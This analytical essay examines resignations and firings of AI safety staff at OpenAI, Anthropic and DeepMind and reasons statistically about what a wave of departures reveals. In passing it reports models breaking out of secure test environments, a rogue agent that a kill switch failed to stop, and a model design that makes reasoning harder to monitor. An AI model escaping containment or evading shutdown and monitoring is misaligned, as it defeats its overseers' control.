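Financial Express reports that critics call these warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. The critics are largely right about the headline numbers. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, as Hubinger roughly did, and another puts it at 0.1%. If everyone is alive in ten years, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. The second forecast would look better by a factor of only about 1.1, which would hardly persuade anyone to change sides. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of everyone dying at about 50%. If everyone survived the decade, even his forecast would look worse than the 0.1% forecast by a factor of only about two.

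By the same arithmetic, ten uneventful years would also do little to confirm that the risk is negligible. So the critics have given a reason not to treat any of the numbers as a measurement, but that reason doesn't favor low numbers over high ones.

Many claims in these texts, including Coxon's about what his colleagues believe, are more testable than the numbers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from advances in AI, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. The survey suggests that the fear is fairly common and predates the recent resignations, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Marks pointed to models that had broken out of secure test environments, which the companies have admitted.

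Reporters can also make a personal opinion look like a company's position. Financial Express wrote that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The figure came from Hubinger, who had introduced it with "I personally think".

Another complaint, from Landymore, is that such resignations are often advertisements for the person leaving, or for the safer company they are about to join or launch. Among the people in the table, Coxon and Sharma fit this description badly. Coxon gave up his shares with no clear idea of what he would do next, and Sharma planned to study poetry.

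### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, should have been well placed to reveal something new. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities), and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

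He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also called for new science on regaining control of autonomous systems.

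The incidents Robinson used as evidence were apparently already known. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions a more recent case in which an automatic shutdown, or "kill switch", failed to stop a rogue agent. The article lists this failure beside the attack without presenting it as new, and by then OpenAI had begun to share more information about models behaving badly. The failure was probably public before Robinson's essay, but it is unclear whether OpenAI itself had disclosed it, or in how much detail. If Robinson was the first to report it, his essay would be one of the few with a new checkable fact.

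The agent's escape was already public, but Robinson added a specialist's view that such incidents were typical of an industry that worked so fast and so flexibly. Press reports of his essay don't mention any particular launch that he thought OpenAI should have stopped, which is what a reader would most like to know from the person who oversaw 12 safety reports.

Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change the culture, but considered this next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. An objector in a slower organization can wait for the next budget or board meeting, but his account implies that at OpenAI there was always another launch before then.

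An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Days earlier, OpenAI had canceled the release of a new version of Astra, its most capable public model, over safety concerns. The cancellation supports part of the claim, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI holds back every model that it should.

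### Why Zarkesh spoke three months later

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned about two weeks before Coxon did. A count of protest resignations that September would not have included him.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists who cover the industry. These conversations strengthened his doubts, and he was surprised by how much his view changed. He says "recent events" compelled him to speak, and adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few have had this experience.

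Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic's staff believe they are more likely than their rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. The same belief gives them a reason to think badly of their rivals, since the case for racing weakens if OpenAI turns out to be reasonably trustworthy. He writes that it was deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and that he didn't fully see how much this way of thinking had distorted his own reasoning until he left.

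The facts he cites in support were public. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. It had also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models. He also credits the company with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These concessions make him more believable, because someone with a grudge would probably have left them out.

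The delay may have helped him see more clearly, away from colleagues who shared his assumptions. But he also spent those months among people who were mostly outside Anthropic and often critical of it, and by his own theory they could have influenced his opinions as his former colleagues did. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, and calls this an olive branch, though he concedes that OpenAI may think a slowdown based on that measure would suit it.

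Because he waited, he probably wrote a longer and fairer text than he would have on his last day. But by then his direct knowledge of Anthropic was three months old, and the company had changed a good deal in that time.

### Eight former employees

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, reports that some left because they feared losing control of the technology, while others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside.

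Coxon gave a more concrete reason than he had in September. He decided to resign after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and thought international cooperation was even less likely to. He had assumed that by the time superintelligence was close, the whole of society would be dealing with it. He was also frightened by what the next models were expected to do, and thought a later generation might produce research ideas as good as his own without direction. He planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people roughly why, and had no idea what came after that.

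Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, some of them on the superalignment team, before moving in 2024 to Anthropic, which he later left. He says OpenAI emphasizes the benefits of AI and so has to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasizes the risks and so needs to believe that its competitors are bad, and that each concludes it should keep building. Seven weeks later Zarkesh, who had worked only at Anthropic, made nearly the same argument about Anthropic. Their agreement is some evidence for the argument, but Zarkesh had talked to hundreds of people by then and may have picked up part of it from them.

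Kokotajlo described a "moral debt", in which a company gathers power now and promises to do good with it later. He also recalled that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to people, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. Thomson described doubters over Vietnam being treated in much the same way. The magazine also reported that, contrary to the usual story, Kokotajlo kept his OpenAI shares in the end. His refusal to sign the exit agreement is no less significant, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

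Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried that safety debates were split between present harms such as bias and the distant prospect of extinction, and neglected the economic shock in between. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there until 2024, later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies, because he didn't think they should evaluate themselves.

According to the Chinese commentary, most of these people had known about the dangers from the start, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the leaders. If so, asking departing staff what they expected the company to do that it didn't would be more useful than asking whether they think AI is dangerous, because they probably thought so when they joined. However, a magazine chose these eight, who were willing to talk, and people who left content or had lost interest would be unlikely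 to appear in the article.

### Staying and speaking

Many of the people who agreed with Coxon kept their jobs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains why they could risk speaking up. The best AI researchers are extremely scarce, some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and their companies can't build better models without them. Gehlbach's model predicts that people in this position will organize, because the leader would lose so much if they left.

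Curi describes several results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A source close to the Trump administration complained that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington.

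An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the policy changes to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Executives also had political reasons to adapt, as public opinion turned against AI and some regulation came to look inevitable. Employees who claim credit for the changes have an interest in seeming influential, and anyone who blames them for a failed negotiation has an interest in portraying them that way. Brockman's canceled donation is the clearest case of employee influence, because the researchers had objected to the recipient in particular.

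Some staff have tried to make this influence less dependent on a few star employees. On 10 September Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which is meant to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who stayed to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". A joint organization could deal with the problem of who speaks first, but its members would need to trust one another enough to admit that they object.

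### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who was on its safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* collects their posts from September. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written, 20 days before he was fired, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

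Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI had let METR's staff work in its offices for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and the company replied the next day.

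| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Korbak was told that it was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. | An investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. |
| Did their safety concerns play a part? | Korbak believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. | No. The company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. |
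| Did they leak anything? | They deny breaking rules. Their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. | There was a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter describes. |
| What happens to outside evaluation? | They fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. | It is finalizing contracts with outside assessors and will announce them within weeks. |

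The researchers' side comes mainly from The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company's side comes mainly from its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, summarizes the Wall Street Journal's later reporting on the investigation. It began after a September article about Astra, whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three in, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design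 details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages. Such messages, like the one Sutskever used to reach OpenAI's board in 2023, show that people feared discovery, but not that they did anything wrong.

Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI first gave the three researchers were probably pretexts. They were weak and differed from person to person, although the company had called all three into separate meetings at the same time, 2 p.m. But a company finishing a single leak inquiry would also be likely to hold the meetings simultaneously, and it might well give each person a vague reason to avoid revealing what it had found.

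Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak had warned for months that people were losing the ability to follow what AI agents think, and the suspected leak was about a design that reportedly makes that thinking harder to follow. OpenAI sees the technical detail as a trade secret, while the researchers see it as a safety problem. Outside experts can't judge the problem unless a researcher tells them something about the design, and the company decides how much she may tell them.

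Outsiders will see whether OpenAI announces its contracts with assessors, and METR knows what Korbak told it. But outsiders cannot check what the investigation found, which is the central question, because OpenAI has chosen not to publish the evidence, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. This leaves the remaining staff unsure what the company punishes. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". Even an employee who believes the company can be unsure how much she may safely tell an outside evaluator, and may decide to say less.

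## What an outsider can infer from a wave of unexplained departures

Even when outsiders can't find out why someone left an AI company, they can count how many people left. Suppose that 14 of the 30 people on a safety team leave within eight months, as Kokotajlo estimated for OpenAI in 2024, and that none of them gives details. Some of the 14 would have left anyway. Among company directors, only unexpected departures predicted trouble, so it makes sense to first estimate how many departures to expect.

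### How many people leave anyway

Journalists quote retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which estimated the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire took the dates from public LinkedIn profiles, so it counted anyone who left without updating their profile as having stayed. The analysis covered 2023 and 2024 and left out younger companies such as xAI.

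The groups behind these percentages were small. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes Anthropic's group as the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic began what was apparently 2023 with 85 employees, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and OpenAI had 375 that February. If 80% of 85 people stay, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 87%, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind may be due to chance. The old rate may also no longer hold, since thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic at about 5,300 employees by September 2026. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that small headcounts and short histories make retention at both companies difficult to assess.

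SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, but it doesn't state the period or give a retention rate for AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. But this ratio also falls when a company hires fewer people, even if resignations don't rise.

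Zeki's figures allow an estimate of turnover at OpenAI because they include its growth rate, about 97% a year. Suppose OpenAI started a year with 1,000 researchers and engineers and ended it with 1,970. At 5.7 arrivals per departure, it would have hired about 1,176 people and lost about 206, or 14% of its average headcount. At that rate, about three-quarters of new employees would stay for two years, a little more than SignalFire's 67%. The estimate is rough because the growth rate is apparently an average over several years, while the ratio of arrivals to departures is for 2025 alone.

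### Is 14 out of 30 unusual?

The expected number of departures depends on what the 67% means. SignalFire describes these employees as "still at the company at the end of their second year", and the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reads the figure the same way. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes it more loosely as the rate for people hired over the last two years. That group would include people who joined last month, and its members would have been there for only about a year on average.

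As SignalFire words it, a third of new employees leave within 24 months. If they leave at a steady pace, 12.5% leave within eight months (1 minus the cube root of 0.67), or about 4 out of 30. On a looser reading, a third leave within about 12 months, so 23.4% leave within eight, or about 7 out of 30. SignalFire did the calculation, so its wording is the better guide, but the looser reading gives a useful upper figure. Both figures are below Kokotajlo's estimate of 14.

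The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of 30 people leave if each decides independently and leaves with probability *p*. That chance is C(30, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Adding it up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance of 14 or more departures, which is about 1 in 220,000 if *p* is 12.5% and about 1 in 225 if *p* is 23.4%.

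Those odds make ordinary turnover look far less plausible than it is, because people don't leave independently. In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left to start a company together. Two months earlier John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Zeki's founder told Nolan that people set up on their own while "bringing some of their friends with them". Rivals recruit groups too. Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up, Thinking Machines. And when a company dissolves a team, as OpenAI did with superalignment, its members all have to decide at the same time whether to leave or take another job there.

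Kokotajlo said the departures in 2024 weren't coordinated. But uncoordinated departures aren't necessarily statistically independent, because people who never discuss leaving can still react to the same reorganization or receive offers from the same rival.

The table shows how much this matters if the 30 people belong to small groups that each leave or stay as a whole. In real groups, some members may leave while others stay.

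| How people leave | Chance of 14 or more departures if ordinary turnover is 12.5% | Chance if it is 23.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 225 |
| In ten groups of three | 1 in 225 | 1 in 16 |
| In six groups of five | 1 in 34 | 1 in 7 |

Outsiders also face a selection effect, because they hear about a team mostly when something striking happens to it. If the industry had 50 teams of this size, a three-year span would contain 225 separate eight-month periods in which a wave could occur. At odds of 1 in 225 per period, one team would be expected to lose 14 people by chance and make the news.

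SignalFire's 67% figure also covers staff from lawyers to receptionists, few of whom get the offers that AI researchers do. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) lists what researchers want besides money, including computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to follow their own approach. Some also think they have only a few years to earn well before AI systems take over part of their work.

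Ordinary turnover can look like a collapse to someone who doesn't know the base rate. Nolan describes heavy losses on the AlphaFold team because 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. But the paper appeared in 2021, and if 78% of staff stay through each two-year period, about 46% of any group will have left after five years, or 13 of 29 people.

The base rate of departures will also change. Exame estimates that shares worth $100,000 when Anthropic granted them in 2023 would now be worth about $23 million on paper. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that vesting conditions and staged limits on selling will determine when staff can sell such shares. Many people will probably leave soon after those limits end, whatever they think of the company. A wave of departures just before then would be more surprising, because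 each person leaving would have had a strong financial reason to wait.

Fourteen departures among 30 people in eight months still looks unusual, but the odds against it are more likely to be tens to one than hundreds of thousands to one.

### Three explanations for the wave

An unusual wave of departures could have at least three kinds of cause. The staff may have seen a specific hidden danger, such as a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. They may disagree with the company about priorities, such as how much computing power safety research gets. Or the causes may be ordinary, such as better offers, tiredness or a reorganization.

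Bayes' rule combines how likely each explanation was beforehand with how likely the wave would be if that explanation were true. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Explanation | Probability before the wave | Chance of such a wave if it is true | The two multiplied | Probability after the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific hidden danger | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 14% |
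| A dispute over priorities | 35% | 0.4 | 0.14 | 79% |
| Ordinary causes | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 7% |

The last column is each product divided by 0.177, the sum of all three. The 0.02 for ordinary causes falls between the odds for groups of three and groups of five at the lower turnover rate.

The wave of departures is 25 times as likely under a hidden danger, and 20 times as likely under a dispute, as under ordinary causes, so it nearly rules out ordinary causes. But it hardly helps an outsider tell the other two apart, because it is only 1.25 times as likely under a danger as under a dispute. The danger becomes more probable mainly because ordinary causes become less probable, which raises the probability of both other explanations. Even if the outsider could rule out ordinary causes completely, the probability of a hidden danger would rise only to 15%.

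Someone who dislikes these numbers can change them.

| What changes | Danger | Dispute | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 79% | 7% |
| Ordinary causes produce such waves five times as often (0.1) | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| The danger starts at 1% and the dispute at 39% | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| The danger starts at 20% and the dispute at 20% | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Only a few of the staff would know about the danger, so it rarely causes a wave (0.1) | 3% | 89% | 8% |

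An outsider's estimate of the danger after a wave of resignations depends heavily on their estimate beforehand. Two people who see the same 14 resignations can put the probability of danger at 3% and 52% without either making an arithmetic mistake, so if they argue about what the resignations show, their disagreement comes from what they believed before.

AI companies share their most sensitive results with only a few people. If three researchers have seen a frightening test result and their colleagues haven't, the result can explain three departures but not 14. A large wave is therefore better evidence of something the whole team knew about, such as a broken promise to provide computing power, than of a secret. A danger known to a few would more probably cause a small cluster of departures among people who had worked on the same model or test, and an outsider who only counts departures would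 miss it.

### What silence adds

Suppose also that none of the 14 gives specifics. If they left for ordinary reasons, this silence is almost certain, say 0.99, because there is nothing to disclose. If they left over a dispute about priorities, it is still very likely, say 0.9, since people in such disputes tend to offer general judgements. If there were a hidden danger, silence would be less likely, and how much less depends on what they would lose by speaking.

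| | Chance of silence if there is a danger | Danger | Dispute | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the wave alone | | 14% | 79% | 7% |
| After the wave and silence, when speaking is costly | 0.5 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| After the wave and silence, when speaking is cheap | 0.1 | 2% | 90% | 8% |

If departing staff are free to speak, their silence is quite reassuring, and the danger is less probable than it was before anyone left. If they aren't, the danger remains more probable than it was before the departures.

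A modest difference in individual courage is enough to explain the two figures for silence. If all 14 knew of the danger and decided independently, a 50% chance that nobody speaks means each had about a 5% chance of speaking, while a 10% chance that nobody speaks means each had about a 15% chance. But the silence would be weaker evidence if only three of them knew, or if each was waiting for someone else to go first.

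In practice, staff leaving an AI company have reasons to stay quiet. Most can now criticize the company in general terms, but confidentiality agreements still cover the kind of detail that would distinguish a hidden danger from a dispute over priorities. Other arrangements also delay or discourage speech. Nolan reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was said to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. Researchers in that position have a reason not to annoy the company while it is paying them, and outsiders may not learn for months that they have stopped work.

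Silence should be more reassuring the longer it lasts, because some former staff wait months before speaking. Saunders took about six months and Zarkesh three, and Campbell gave her account under oath in 2026. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a week without specifics, but five years of silence would be quite reassuring. Unfortunately, they may need to decide what to do long before then.

A company can't reasonably cite its former employees' silence as evidence that nothing is wrong until it releases them from confidentiality for serious safety concerns.

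### What departures leave out

Even an outsider who was certain that a hidden danger had caused the wave would lack most of the information she needed to act on it, because the same 14 departures could happen in very different situations.

| What the outsider doesn't know | One possibility | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger it is | A model can help an amateur make a poison. | Thieves could easily steal the model from the company's computers. |
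| How severe it is | It could harm a few hundred customers. | It could kill millions of people. |
| How soon it could do harm | The company releases the model next week. | The problem will arise only in systems that don't exist yet. |
| Whether the company fixed it | Managers repaired the fault after the third resignation. | Managers decided to live with it. |

These gaps matter because the right response differs in each case. A government that feared theft would send security specialists, who would be useless against the poison. Whether the company has since fixed the problem is the easiest question to overlook. People who resign rarely announce later that it has, and after a few months they may not know. A wave of resignations can therefore keep worrying outsiders long after its cause has gone.

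The public also sees a distorted selection of departures. Reporters write about people who leave publicly, and they often combine separate departures into one story. Barrett grouped the February 2026 resignations of Hitzig and Sharma with a backlash over offensive output from xAI's chatbot, Grok, and described a "mounting tension inside AI labs". Hitzig had objected to advertising and Sharma had given no specific reason for leaving, so neither resignation pointed to a hidden danger.

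People interpret resignations partly through what they already believe, much as Platformer predicted they would interpret the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. It expected people who feared AI to see confirmation and people who didn't to see more alarm without evidence. The kind of team people leave also strongly affects how others explain their departure. Thinking Machines lost several co-founders and researchers within a year, some of them to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) treated a cluster of these exits in January as a sign that new AI companies struggle to compete with established ones. If the same number of people had left a safety team for a rival, journalists would probably have asked what they had seen there.

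Rivals and critics gain from a damaging explanation. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, which Anthropic's admirers could present as a sign that staff had lost confidence in OpenAI. But OpenAI had several times as many people to lose, and SignalFire doesn't explain whether it allowed for that. SignalFire attributed part of the difference to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

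John Schulman's departure from OpenAI fits several different stories. Goldman counted him among the staff who had left OpenAI's long-term safety work by August 2024. He went to Anthropic, which gained a researcher and had the more cautious reputation. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*, he was also one of about 20 former OpenAI employees whom Murati brought to Thinking Machines, where he became chief scientist. A critic of OpenAI, an admirer of Anthropic and a reporter on the market for researchers could each accurately cite him as an example.

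Outsiders hear least about the people who stay. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 16 of the 30 were still at OpenAI, and nobody has published what most of them thought. They may have been satisfied, afraid, or changing the company from inside, as the researchers Curi described in 2026 seem to have done. A count of departures also misses new hires. A team that loses 14 of its 30 members and hires 20 people has grown to 36, though it has probably lost much of its experience.

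### Warning or noise?

The argument for treating such a wave as a serious warning is that safety researchers are the best-informed witnesses outsiders have, and they gave up good jobs to leave. An 8% chance of a specific hidden danger also matters when the danger might kill a great many people, just as an engineer would close a bridge that she thought had an 8% chance of collapsing.

But the illustration began at 5%, so the wave and the silence together added only three of those eight percentage points. Suppose that an inspection would certainly find the danger and prevent the harm. It is then worth doing whenever it costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance that the danger exists. The resignations therefore change the decision only if the inspection costs between 5% and 8% of the harm. For a danger that could kill millions, almost any inspection would cost less than 5% of the harm,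 so inspecting AI companies would be justified even if nobody had resigned. The wave is more useful for deciding which company to inspect first if there are too few inspectors for all of them.

The departures can be a warning even if the company isn't hiding a danger. In the illustration, the cause is probably a dispute over priorities, and such disputes can lead to harm. By Campbell's account, Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. That involved no secret about the model, but a company that regularly releases products before they are checked will sooner or later release something the check would have caught.

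People who discount the wave point to the job market. AI researchers change jobs constantly, in groups and for enormous sums, and often go to companies that build the same technology. According to a Zeki analysis reported by Nolan, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who left because they thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build, they argue, would be unlikely to join a competitor building it. Safety staff were also worried about AI before they were hired, so it is not new information that they are still worried when they leave. Some prominent researchers also dismiss the worry itself as exaggerated.

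Rival companies want other researchers at least as much as safety researchers, so if recruitment explains the wave, the company's other research teams should have lost people at a similar rate over the same months. If 14 of 30 safety staff left while one in ten of the other researchers did, general demand for researchers can't be the whole explanation, though Anthropic might still have appealed especially to safety staff. No outsider seems to have made this comparison for OpenAI in 2024, though its personnel department could presumably do so easily.

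Long-standing worry also can't explain why people left when they did. Staff who feared advanced AI before they joined had put up with that fear for years, so something else must have changed, whether it was the company, their estimate of the danger or the offers from elsewhere. For Kokotajlo it was the company. He told Goldman that its changing culture had begun to worry him before the board crisis of November 2023, and that afterwards Altman and Brockman seemed to be "consolidating power", though he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. After he left, he called OpenAI's opposition to California's 2024 AI safety bill "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He recalled that people at OpenAI and across the industry had planned to study the long-term risks, get companies to commit voluntarily to what they would do when a system became dangerous, and then use those commitments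 as a template for laws. He could have made either complaint without having seen a hidden danger, and outsiders could read the bill and OpenAI's objections for themselves.
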